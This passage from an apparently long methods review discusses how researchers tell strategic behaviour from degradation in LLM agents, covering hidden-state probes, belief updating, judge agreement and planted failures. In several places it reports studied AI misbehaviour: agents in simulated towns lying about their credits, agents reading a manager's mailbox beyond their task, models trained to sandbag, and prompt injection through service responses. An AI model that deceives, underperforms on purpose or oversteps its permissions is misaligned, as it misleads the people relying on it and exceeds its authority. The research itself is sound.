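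Huynh and colleagues avoided this by asking each question in a separate call. The model received the prompt for that round with a question in place of the request for a move, and its answer never entered the game. Across the lowest and highest risk levels they tested with questions, no model's average contribution differed from its average in the original games by more than 0.6 units, and none of the differences was statistically significant.

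*Auditing Belief-Conditioned LLM Agents in Hidden-Information Social Deduction Games* takes a different approach.

The 2026 paper describes software for a hidden-role game that saves each agent's beliefs alongside its votes and speeches, then compares the beliefs with the truth after the game. Nobody has to reconstruct later what the agent reported at the time. But the beliefs also guide the agents' play, so they are part of the agent as well as a measurement of it.

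### Reading beliefs from internal activity

A model may hold information that it doesn't report when asked. *Why Do LLMs Struggle in Strategic Play?* (Sobotka, Karabag and Topcu, 2026) looked for such information inside Llama 3.1 70B, Qwen3 32B and gpt-oss 20B.

As a model processes a prompt, each of its layers produces a long list of numbers called a hidden state. A linear probe multiplies each number by a weight and adds up the results to predict something about the game, such as the opponent's card. Sobotka and colleagues took the hidden state from the last token of the prompt, just before the model chose its move. They trained each probe on games where they knew the answer and tested it on games left out of training, without changing the language model.

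They used three kinds of game:

- In the repeated games, the model and an opponent each choose A or B. The opponent picks its moves at random with fixed probabilities, which the model has to infer.
- In a variant of Kuhn poker, three players bet on hidden cards numbered 1 to 20.
- In The Chameleon, four players each give a one-word clue to a secret word that one of them, the chameleon, doesn't know. The others try to identify the chameleon, who tries to work out the word.

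Sobotka and colleagues also asked each model in words for the same information. The probes were more accurate than the models' answers in four of five cases: the opponent's probabilities, the equilibrium of a game, an opponent's card and the identity of the chameleon. The answers were more accurate for the secret word, where the researchers couldn't train an ordinary probe and used a cruder method.

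The comparison somewhat favors the probes, because they were trained on many labeled games while the models answered without practice. The models also had to answer without first reasoning in writing. When GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4.6 could reason first, their stated beliefs were much more accurate in almost all cases tested. A wrong answer given without reasoning is therefore weak evidence that the agent lacks the information.

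### What does a linear probe prove?

A successful probe shows that a simple calculation can extract information about the fact from the model's hidden state. It doesn't show that the model worked the fact out, since the probe may have done that itself. Sobotka and colleagues tested this by training the same kind of linear predictor on the raw game information. This predictor was near chance for the equilibrium and the opponent's type, so the model must have done some of the computation for those two. It did almost as well as the probe for the opponent's probabilities, which can be estimated by counting past moves.

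A successful probe also doesn't show that the model uses the information. Sobotka and colleagues tested this by adding the probe's weights to the hidden state to push the model toward a different belief about its opponent. In the repeated games, this moved the model's play in the expected direction in about 70% of trials, where chance would give 50%. In poker, gpt-oss 20B's play moved in the expected direction about as often as chance would predict. The effect on play is real in some games but weak. The researchers use "belief" to mean the most accurate estimate that a linear probe can extract, and they acknowledge that the model's choice may depend on something more complex.

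A probe may also stop working during a long run. *Linear representations in language models can change dramatically over a conversation* (2026) reports that a model can represent the same information as factual at the start of a conversation and as non-factual at the end. If a probe trained on early rounds gives strange readings at round 310, the agent's belief may have changed, or the model may only be encoding the same belief differently. To find out which, the experimenter would have to train and test the probe on other games that had reached a similar stage. Testing it on general knowledge wouldn't be enough, because in that paper the representation of generic information mostly stayed stable while the representation of what the conversation was about shifted.

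Internal probes also require access to hidden states, which companies that host closed models don't provide.

### Beliefs that respond less and less

Sobotka and colleagues used the same kind of updating test as in the reciprocator example. After each new observation, they compared the change in the model's log odds with the change that Bayes' rule required. The correlation between the two across many games is the Bayesian Coherence Coefficient. The slope of the line relating them shows whether the updates are the right size. Both figures are needed because the imaginary agent that updates too little would have a perfect correlation of 1 but a slope of only 0.3.

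In early rounds, the beliefs decoded from the models' hidden states followed Bayes' rule more closely than their stated beliefs did. By round 10 of the repeated games, the coefficient for the decoded beliefs had fallen below half its initial value. In poker and The Chameleon, this took only three turns. For Llama in the repeated games, the slope fell from near 1, so the model increasingly underreacted to new evidence.

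These prompts were short, so the decline probably didn't come from an overfull context. Part of it could come from the probes, which have to produce more and more extreme odds as evidence accumulates. But coherence also declined for stated beliefs, which involve no internal probe. It declined more slowly for GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4.6. Ten rounds are too few to extrapolate to 300, but the result suggests looking for a specific form of degradation, in which an agent knows its partner has changed but hardly adjusts its expectations.

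The researchers also found that the opponent's first and most recent moves were the easiest to decode from Llama's hidden state in round 15, and the middle ones were the hardest. An experimenter who asks only about the first round and the last few might therefore overestimate how well the agent knows its history.

### Knowing better than it plays

An agent can have accurate beliefs and still play badly. For the repeated games, Sobotka and colleagues calculated which action would earn the most if the decoded belief about the opponent were true. Choosing that action would have raised the model's expected payoff in about 95% of games. Llama's actual play covered only 34.4% of the distance between random choice and the best possible play.

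The decoded belief in this test was the opponent's probabilities, which a predictor working from the raw history could estimate almost as well. The result therefore shows that the information for better play was available, but not that the model had inferred the probabilities from it. However, the models also failed to act on the beliefs they stated in words, which makes the criticism of them harder to dismiss. This failure was partly due to a preference for the letter A. Llama often gave A a probability above 90% when A was the better action, but usually gave B a much lower probability when B was better.

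Newer models have narrowed this gap. Acting on its own stated beliefs would have improved GPT-5.4 mini's payoff in only 8.5% of games with two actions, but in 28.1% of games with three.

The calculation doesn't carry over directly from these games to the prisoner's dilemma. The opponent in these games ignored the model's moves, so the best action depended only on the current round. In the prisoner's dilemma, a partner can retaliate, so the current move also affects later payoffs. If the experimenter considered only the next round, defection would look best whatever the agent believed. The experimenter therefore has to ask the agent how its partner would respond to cooperation and to defection.

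Huynh and colleagues found a similar mismatch between models' answers and how they played. At a 10% risk of catastrophe, contributing nothing and missing the target leaves a player with 36 units on average, compared with 20 for contributing its share. When asked about this, Claude Haiku 4.5, Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite and GPT-5.6 Luna mostly answered correctly, and they changed their answers when the risk was 90%. But the questioned players contributed an average of 20.1 units at 10% risk and 20.3 at 90%.

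The players may have seemed not to act on a belief because the prompt never told them to maximize their own money. In a separate experiment whose prompt did, Luna contributed 7.7 units at the low risk and 20.1 at the high one, so its apparent failure was at least partly due to the unspecified goal. Haiku still contributed about 20 units at both, which could reflect a strong aversion to risk.

### Joining beliefs to moves

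Belief probes are most useful when the experimenter compares the answers with what the agent does:

| | Moves fit the beliefs and the goal | Moves don't fit |
|---|---|---|
| **Accurate beliefs** | A strategic change is likely | The agent isn't using what it knows, or has a different goal |
| **False beliefs** | The agent is following a sensible plan based on bad information | Both the information and its use have failed |

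In the prisoner's dilemma, an agent that defects for 5 points because it knows its partner always cooperates belongs in the top left. An agent that wants points but keeps defecting, even though it knows cooperation now earns more points whatever its partner does, belongs in the top right. The agent with the swapped labels belongs in the bottom left, along with the shopkeeper that stopped restocking because it had the wrong closing date.

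Two errors can also cancel out. Suppose an agent wants to defect and wrongly believes that A means "defect", but chooses B out of habit. It defects as intended, so its moves look sensible, and only asking it what the labels mean reveals the problem.

### Lying or confused?

An agent's public statements are a poor guide to its beliefs because it may be lying. Akkil and colleagues measured deception in the simulated towns of Emergence World by having Gemini 2.5 Flash classify all 70,489 logged actions, including messages and private diary entries. They then checked each flagged statement against the records of credits, votes and actions:

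| Town | Confirmed deception | Impossible to check | Not deception | All flagged statements |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude | 18, plus 11 from declared experiments | 0 | 0 | 29 |
| Mixed | 12 | 9 | 7 | 28 |
| Gemini | 5 | 8 | 3 | 16 |
| Grok | 4 | 0 | 4 | 8 |
| GPT-5-mini | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

The classifier made serious mistakes, such as flagging an agent that had truthfully reported a theft. The counts are also higher than the number of separate incidents, because a claim sent to five agents counts five times. Claude's 29 flags, for example, came from about six episodes.

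Most of the confirmed cases were agents that asked for credits while claiming to have none. The ledger proves that these claims were false, but not that the agents knew they were. Akkil and colleagues call the deception deliberate, and in one case they give a reason. Mira, an agent in the Grok town, held about 15 credits while announcing that it was dying and needed one. They argue that Mira repeated the claim for too long for an outdated prompt to explain it.

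An agent can still be confused in other ways. A false note in its memory can survive many new prompts, as it did for the island agent that believed its building command was unreliable. Mira also never recharged its energy. If its energy was almost gone and it knew it had 15 credits, it should have spent some, so its inaction suggests that it may have believed its own claim. If it had plenty of energy, a lie is more likely.

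In the mixed town, Genome told another agent "1 CC sent" two seconds after the transfer had failed. It may have lied, or it may have planned the transfer and the message together and not yet processed the error.

A neutral question can help show whether the agent is lying or confused. The experimenter restores the checkpoint from just before the agent told its neighbors it had "0" credits, and has the software ask for its balance as a routine status check, in a separate continuation that no other agent sees. If the agent answers "15" there, it has the right information and is misleading its neighbors. If it answers "0" again, it is probably confused, though it might be keeping up the lie. The experimenter can also offer it something useful for ten credits, which an agent that thinks it has none should not try to buy.

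Diaries can provide similar evidence without any intervention. If an agent wrote that it had 15 credits and planned to claim it had none, that would be strong evidence of a lie. The best evidence of intent in the Claude town is similar but comes from messages. In the 11 cases that Akkil and colleagues set aside, agents openly arranged to spread false claims as an experiment on the other residents.

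However, a diary is also part of the agent's memory. If an agent writes "I have 0 credits" to stay consistent with a lie it has told, the software may later show it that entry as a fact about its past. The agent might then repeat the claim as an honest mistake.

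## How can a diagnosis be checked, and how should the tests be combined?

In most published diagnoses of agent failures, a judge (a person or another model) reads the transcript of a finished run and names the cause, which is a much simpler method than these tests.

Cao, Zeng and colleagues (2026), in *Authorization Drift in LLM Agents*, used this method on a question similar to whether a change came from strategy or degradation. They study agents that go beyond what a task permits, for example by searching a manager's mailbox when asked to draft an email. They sampled 600 runs in which this happened and had three models judge the first violation in each. By majority vote, the judges classified 85.4% of the violations as purposeful, meaning that the action helped with the task, with no sign of error, and another 12.0% as purposeful with some sign of error.

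That makes it sound as if nearly all the violations were strategic. But agreement among judges is usually measured with kappa, and here it was close to zero:

κ = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement)

Kappa is 1 if the judges always agree and 0 if they agree only as often as they would by chance. Cohen's kappa is for two judges, and Fleiss' kappa is for more. The three judges agreed 92.4% of the time on whether a violation served the task, but Fleiss' kappa was only 0.045, which implies that chance agreement was about 92%. Chance agreement is this high when almost every case gets the same label, because judges who assigned labels at random in those proportions would still agree almost every time.

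So the low kappa shows that the sample had too few errors to tell whether the judges could recognize one, not that they were guessing. Gwet's AC1, a statistic designed for lopsided labels, was 0.921. *ToolFailBench* (2026) reports a similar case, a rare type of failure on which raw agreement was 0.95 and kappa was 0.23.

When the judges gave reasons for the failures, their agreement was barely above chance (Fleiss' kappa = 0.085). Cao and colleagues call the whole analysis exploratory, and no human checked the labels. Purposeful behavior is also not always strategic, since an agent that has forgotten it isn't allowed to read the mailbox can still search it to write a better email.

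### What changes a judge's answer

The wording of a judge's instructions can matter more than the choice of judge. *Agreeing on the Answer but Not the Reason* (Beesetty, 2026) used Claude Sonnet 5 to sort wrong answers to math problems by type of failure. In one type, the model notices a necessary part of the problem and then drops or misuses it. Native speakers of the 11 languages in the study agreed with Claude on whether an answer was correct (κ = 0.932), but hardly at all on whether a failure was of this type (κ = 0.093). Pairs of human raters agreed at κ = 0.659.

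Beesetty then gave Claude the same instructions as the humans, with a narrower definition, an example and a yes-or-no question. Claude's agreement with the second group of human raters rose from 0.147 to 0.636.

The order of the categories also mattered, because half of the failures showed evidence of more than one type and the software kept whichever type it checked first. Depending on the order, the share of failures classified as dropped or misused parts ranged from 26.4% to 76.4%. A study that checks for strategy before degradation could have a similar problem, because a confused agent can also have a plan. *Scheming in the wild* (2026), which collects real incidents of apparent scheming by AI systems, tells its classifier to assume ordinary error when in doubt. This is a sensible way to avoid false accusations, but it also lowers the count of strategic cases.

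Judges can also agree and all be wrong. *A Contradiction Judge Counted Reported Teammate Errors as Hallucinations* (2026) notes that agreement among model judges shows reliability, not validity. One way to test validity is to compare the judges' answers with continuations. *Executable Prefix Values for Locating Agent Failures* did this for 47 failed coding runs, restarting the agent from many points to see how its chance of success changed. Four judges, including GPT-6 Astra, then looked for the first mistake in each run. Only 7 of their 188 answers named the step where the chance of success fell most.

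That comparison is a little unfair, since the first mistake need not be the most damaging one. But the researchers directly tested 95 steps that the judges named, and the measured chance of success didn't fall at 64 of them. They may have missed some small drops, because an estimate could use as few as 16 continuations on each side of a step. Two of the judges also found a mistake in eight of ten successful runs.

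Judges do better when they have something concrete to check. In *Benchmarking LLM Judges for Mobile Agent Evaluation* (2026), two raters sorted 30 judging errors into seven causes defined by observable behavior, and agreed on 29. *Verifying the Verifiers* let a judge run code and tests while it investigated software failures. The judge's agreement reached a kappa of about 0.83, compared with 0.929 among humans. In the prisoner's dilemma, however, there is no code for the judge to run. *Rethinking Failure Attribution in Multi-Agent Systems* adds that many failures have several plausible causes, so benchmarks that accept only one make judges look worse than they are.

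### How often do researchers intervene?

Pakhomov and Nijkamp tried to count how many studies of agent failure go beyond reading transcripts. They had two model coders classify 41 papers from a reading list. The first coder found 22 papers that changed an agent's history or state partway through a run and then let the agent continue, and the second found 13. The first found only one paper that restored a full working state and continued the same agent from it, and the second found three. These figures are only a rough guide because the coders read summaries rather than the papers, and the list was a convenience sample.

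Pakhomov and Nijkamp also audited a taxonomy of their own, using runs from ActBench, in which attackers hide malicious instructions in the material an agent reads. Of the successful attacks, 84.9% came through responses from outside services. That is close to the share of labeled tasks that had the attack there, 84.6%, so it doesn't show that agents trust those responses more than other material. After adjustment for the type of attack and behavior, the odds ratio was 1.15, where 1 means no difference, with a 95% interval from 0.63 to 2.02.

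The figure of 85.4% purposeful violations may have a similar explanation. Cao and colleagues built an attractive but forbidden shortcut into every task, and an agent that takes one will usually look purposeful. In a benchmark full of long, garbled histories, the same judges might have attributed violations to error much more often.

### Planting a known cause

A better way to check a diagnostic test is to try it on agents whose behavior changed for a known reason. The experimenter needs several kinds:

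- Scripted strategists are programs with a fixed rule, such as defecting forever after the partner's first defection. They can't answer questions, so they only check tests that use moves.
- Instructed agents are language models that a private message tells to change plan, for example to start exploiting the partner in round 301.
- Damaged agents have a history in which the experimenter has scrambled the rounds, swapped the names of the options or inserted errors.
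- Unchanged agents show how often a test finds a change that never happened.

Someone other than the tester should plant the causes and shuffle the runs. The tester must also work through software that hides the private messages, since seeing them in the context would reveal the answer. Taylor, Black and colleagues (2025), in *Auditing Games for Sandbagging*, ran a blind exercise of this kind that included models trained to underperform deliberately. In its first phase, the testers classified only one of five models correctly and flagged all three harmless ones.

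Suppose the tester asks 200 damaged agents and 200 strategic ones which option means "cooperate". If 160 of the damaged agents answer wrongly, the test has a hit rate of 80%. If 20 of the strategic agents also answer wrongly, perhaps because they misread the question, the false-alarm rate is 10%. Dividing the hit rate by the false-alarm rate gives a likelihood ratio of 8, so a wrong answer is eight times as likely from a damaged agent as from a strategic one.

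That ratio depends on which kinds of damage the experimenter planted. If half of the damaged agents had been stuck in loops but knew the option names as well as the strategists did, the hit rate would fall to 45% and the ratio to 4.5. The experimenter should therefore report hit rates separately for each kind of damage.

### Planted errors can be too easy to find

The largest collection of planted failures is *Who&When Pro*, with 12,326 failed runs. Its software exactly replays the start of a successful run, injects one error and lets the agent continue. According to *ReCast* (2026), which trains a model on these runs, the benchmark keeps an error only if it turns success into failure. Each run therefore has a known faulty step, which natural failures lack.

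But a judge may be able to find that step without understanding the failure. Xu and Gao (2026), in *Auditing Failure Attribution*, trained a simple classifier on the words of individual steps. It never compared steps, yet it found the faulty one in all 311 runs of a text-game agent. GPT-4.1, which read each run in full, found it in 58.8% of them.

In these runs the agent's written reasoning also stopped right after the injected error. Models that Xu and Gao trained on the benchmark's labels scored at least 99.7%, but their scores fell by 31 to 99 percentage points when the researchers added ordinary reasoning after the error. The models had apparently learned to look for where the reasoning ended. Canale and Soulis cite a similar shortcut on older benchmarks, where always blaming the last step was right 67% to 96% of the time.

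Xu and Gao also compared injected errors with natural ones in AFTraj, a benchmark that contains both. The table gives the share of failures in which each method found the first faulty turn:

| | 108 injected errors | 55 natural failures |
|---|---|---|
| Classifier that sees one turn at a time | 65.7% | 20.0% |
| GPT-4.1 | 48.1% | 54.5% |

A researcher who validated both methods only on injected errors would have chosen the worse one for natural failures. Some of the gap may be due to subject matter, because every coding failure in the test was injected. When the comparison was limited to one type of task, the classifier's advantage on injected errors fell from 45.7 points to 12.5, and the remaining difference could be due to chance.

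Planted behavior probably differs from natural behavior in other ways too. Planted degradation usually arrives all at once, while a summary may lose accuracy over hundreds of rounds. A planted error may also sound unlike the agent's own text, so the agent may be more likely to question it. An agent instructed to follow a strategy has the plan written in its context, which makes its reasons easier to get right than those of an agent that worked out the plan itself.

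The experimenter can narrow this gap by letting errors arise naturally instead of writing them. For example, the software can summarize the same history repeatedly until a summary swaps the option names. The experimenter can then prove the error from the log. This method still covers only faults that the experimenter can recognize in the record, so it wouldn't help validate a test for subtler failures of reasoning.

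### Drift scores measure how much, not why

*Agent Drift* proposes combining 12 measures into a single score, the Agent Stability Index. The measures fall into four groups and include how similar an agent's answers are over time and how often it uses each tool. Each measure runs from 0 to 1, where 1 means perfect stability. The method flags drift if the index stays below 0.75 for three consecutive windows of 50 interactions.

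The index can't distinguish strategy from degradation, as two invented agents show:

| Group | Weight | Agent with a sound new plan | Agent that has lost its notes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Response consistency | 0.30 | 0.60 | 0.70 |
| Tool use | 0.25 | 0.50 | 0.70 |
| Coordination with other agents | 0.25 | 0.70 | 0.50 |
| Behavioral boundaries | 0.20 | 0.90 | 0.75 |
| **Index** | | **0.66** | **0.66** |

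Both would set off the alarm, but an agent stuck in a loop might not, because repeating the same action looks stable on most of the measures.

The paper's figures also come from 847 simulated workflows, with synthetic labels for which answers were correct, rather than from real agents. The drop in task success from 87.3% to 50.6% is a projection. The limitations section mentions data from financial services and observation windows of up to 18 months, which could lead readers to think the data came from real agents. Researchers could still use an index like this to flag which runs to examine.

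### The running example from start to finish

One example is the agent that cooperated for 300 rounds and then defected for 200. Its partner defected in round 300, and the software then condensed the history into a summary. The experimenter starts with even odds of degradation versus strategy and multiplies the odds by a likelihood ratio after each test. Ratios above 1 favor degradation. The test results and ratios in this example are invented.

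| Test | Result | Ratio on its own | Ratio given the earlier results |
|---|---|---|---|
| Locate the change | It began in round 301 | 1 | 1 |
| Check comprehension | The agent thinks B means "cooperate", as the summary wrongly states | 8 | 8 |
| Run continuations | It rarely switches unless the summary has swapped the names | 3 | 2 |
| Edit the history | With the names corrected, it usually keeps cooperating | 6 | 3 |
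| Change the incentives | It responds to new payoffs only if the announcement restates the names | 4 | 1.25 |
| Ask for reasons | It explains that it is choosing B in order to cooperate | 3 | 1 |
| **Final odds** | | **1,728 to 1** | **60 to 1** |

The tests run roughly from least to most effort, counting both computing and people's time. Locating the change requires only the log. The location doesn't favor either explanation here, but it shows where to put the checkpoints. Asking twenty comprehension questions at each of rounds 250 and 310 takes 40 calls to the model. Running forty continuations of 20 rounds from each of three checkpoints takes 2,400 calls. Asking the agent for its reasons is quick, but someone has to check every claim in the answers.

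Multiplying the ratios in the third column gives a 99.94% probability of degradation. This is far too high, because multiplying treats the tests as independent when most of them detect the same mistake about the option names.

The example of 200 damaged and 200 strategic agents shows how this goes wrong. As before, 160 damaged agents and 20 strategic ones get the names wrong, a ratio of 8. Suppose 120 damaged agents and 40 strategic ones also describe their defection as cooperation, a ratio of 3. If the two results were independent, both would occur in 96 damaged agents and four strategic ones, and the combined ratio would be 24.

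But an agent that has the names wrong will naturally describe defection as cooperation. If three quarters of such agents in each group do so, both results occur in 120 damaged agents and 15 strategic ones. The combined ratio is still 8, so the explanation adds no evidence beyond the comprehension test.

The last column adjusts for this overlap and gives odds of 60 to 1 for degradation, or 98.4%. The best way to get such figures is to run the whole sequence on planted cases and count how often each combination of results appears. Without that, it is safer to count only the strongest of the tests that depend on the same belief. The answer also depends on the starting odds. If the experimenter had initially thought strategy nine times as likely as degradation, the same evidence would put degradation at about 87%.

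### When the tests disagree

Results won't usually line up this well. Here are two invented patterns in which the agent knows all the relevant facts but the other tests conflict:

| Test | Pattern A | Pattern B |
|---|---|---|
| Continuations | It switches only if the partner defects in round 300 | Same |
| History edits at round 310 | It cooperates again if the partner's defection is removed | It cooperates again only if its own defections are removed |
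| New payoffs that favor cooperation | It keeps defecting | It follows them at round 301 but ignores them at round 310 |
| Reasons | "I am punishing my partner" | It planned to punish for two rounds, but continued |

In pattern A, the agent's moves change with the evidence but not with the incentives. The experimenter can conclude that the partner's defection caused the switch and that lost facts probably didn't. Whether the switch was strategic depends on what the agent wants. It may care more about retaliation than about points, or it may understand the new payoffs without using them when it chooses. A fair verdict would be "a response to the partner's defection, with an unclear goal".

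The verdict on Pattern B is mixed. The first two defections look strategic, since they depended on the partner's move, fit a plan the agent had stated beforehand, and would have stopped if the payoffs had changed. By round 310, the agent's moves depend on its own recent moves and no longer on the payoffs, which suggests copying. The experimenter can conclude only that a strategic punishment probably turned into a habit between rounds 303 and 310. Testing checkpoints in between could narrow that range.

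The evidence in pattern B points to two causes at different times. Averaging the results into a 50% chance of degradation would wrongly suggest uncertainty about a single cause. Someone measuring how cooperative the model is could count rounds 301 and 302 as genuine retaliation and report the later rounds separately.

### What should a report disclose?

A report that blames an agent's history should include the history edit and the replay check that Pakhomov and Nijkamp call for. Beesetty recommends reporting how often failure categories overlap and trying the categories in a different order. For a diagnosis of strategy or degradation, a report should also include:

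- the model version, sampling settings and full prompts, including any summaries the software wrote
- how the experimenter chose the run and the change point, and which tests they planned before seeing the results
- every wording and history edit they tried, including those that had no effect
- the number of original runs as well as the number of continuations from each
- raw agreement, kappa and the count of each label, if judges read the transcripts
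- hit and false-alarm rates for each kind of planted cause, with natural errors listed separately
- the starting odds, which likelihood ratios came from measurements and which from guesses, and how the calculation handled related tests
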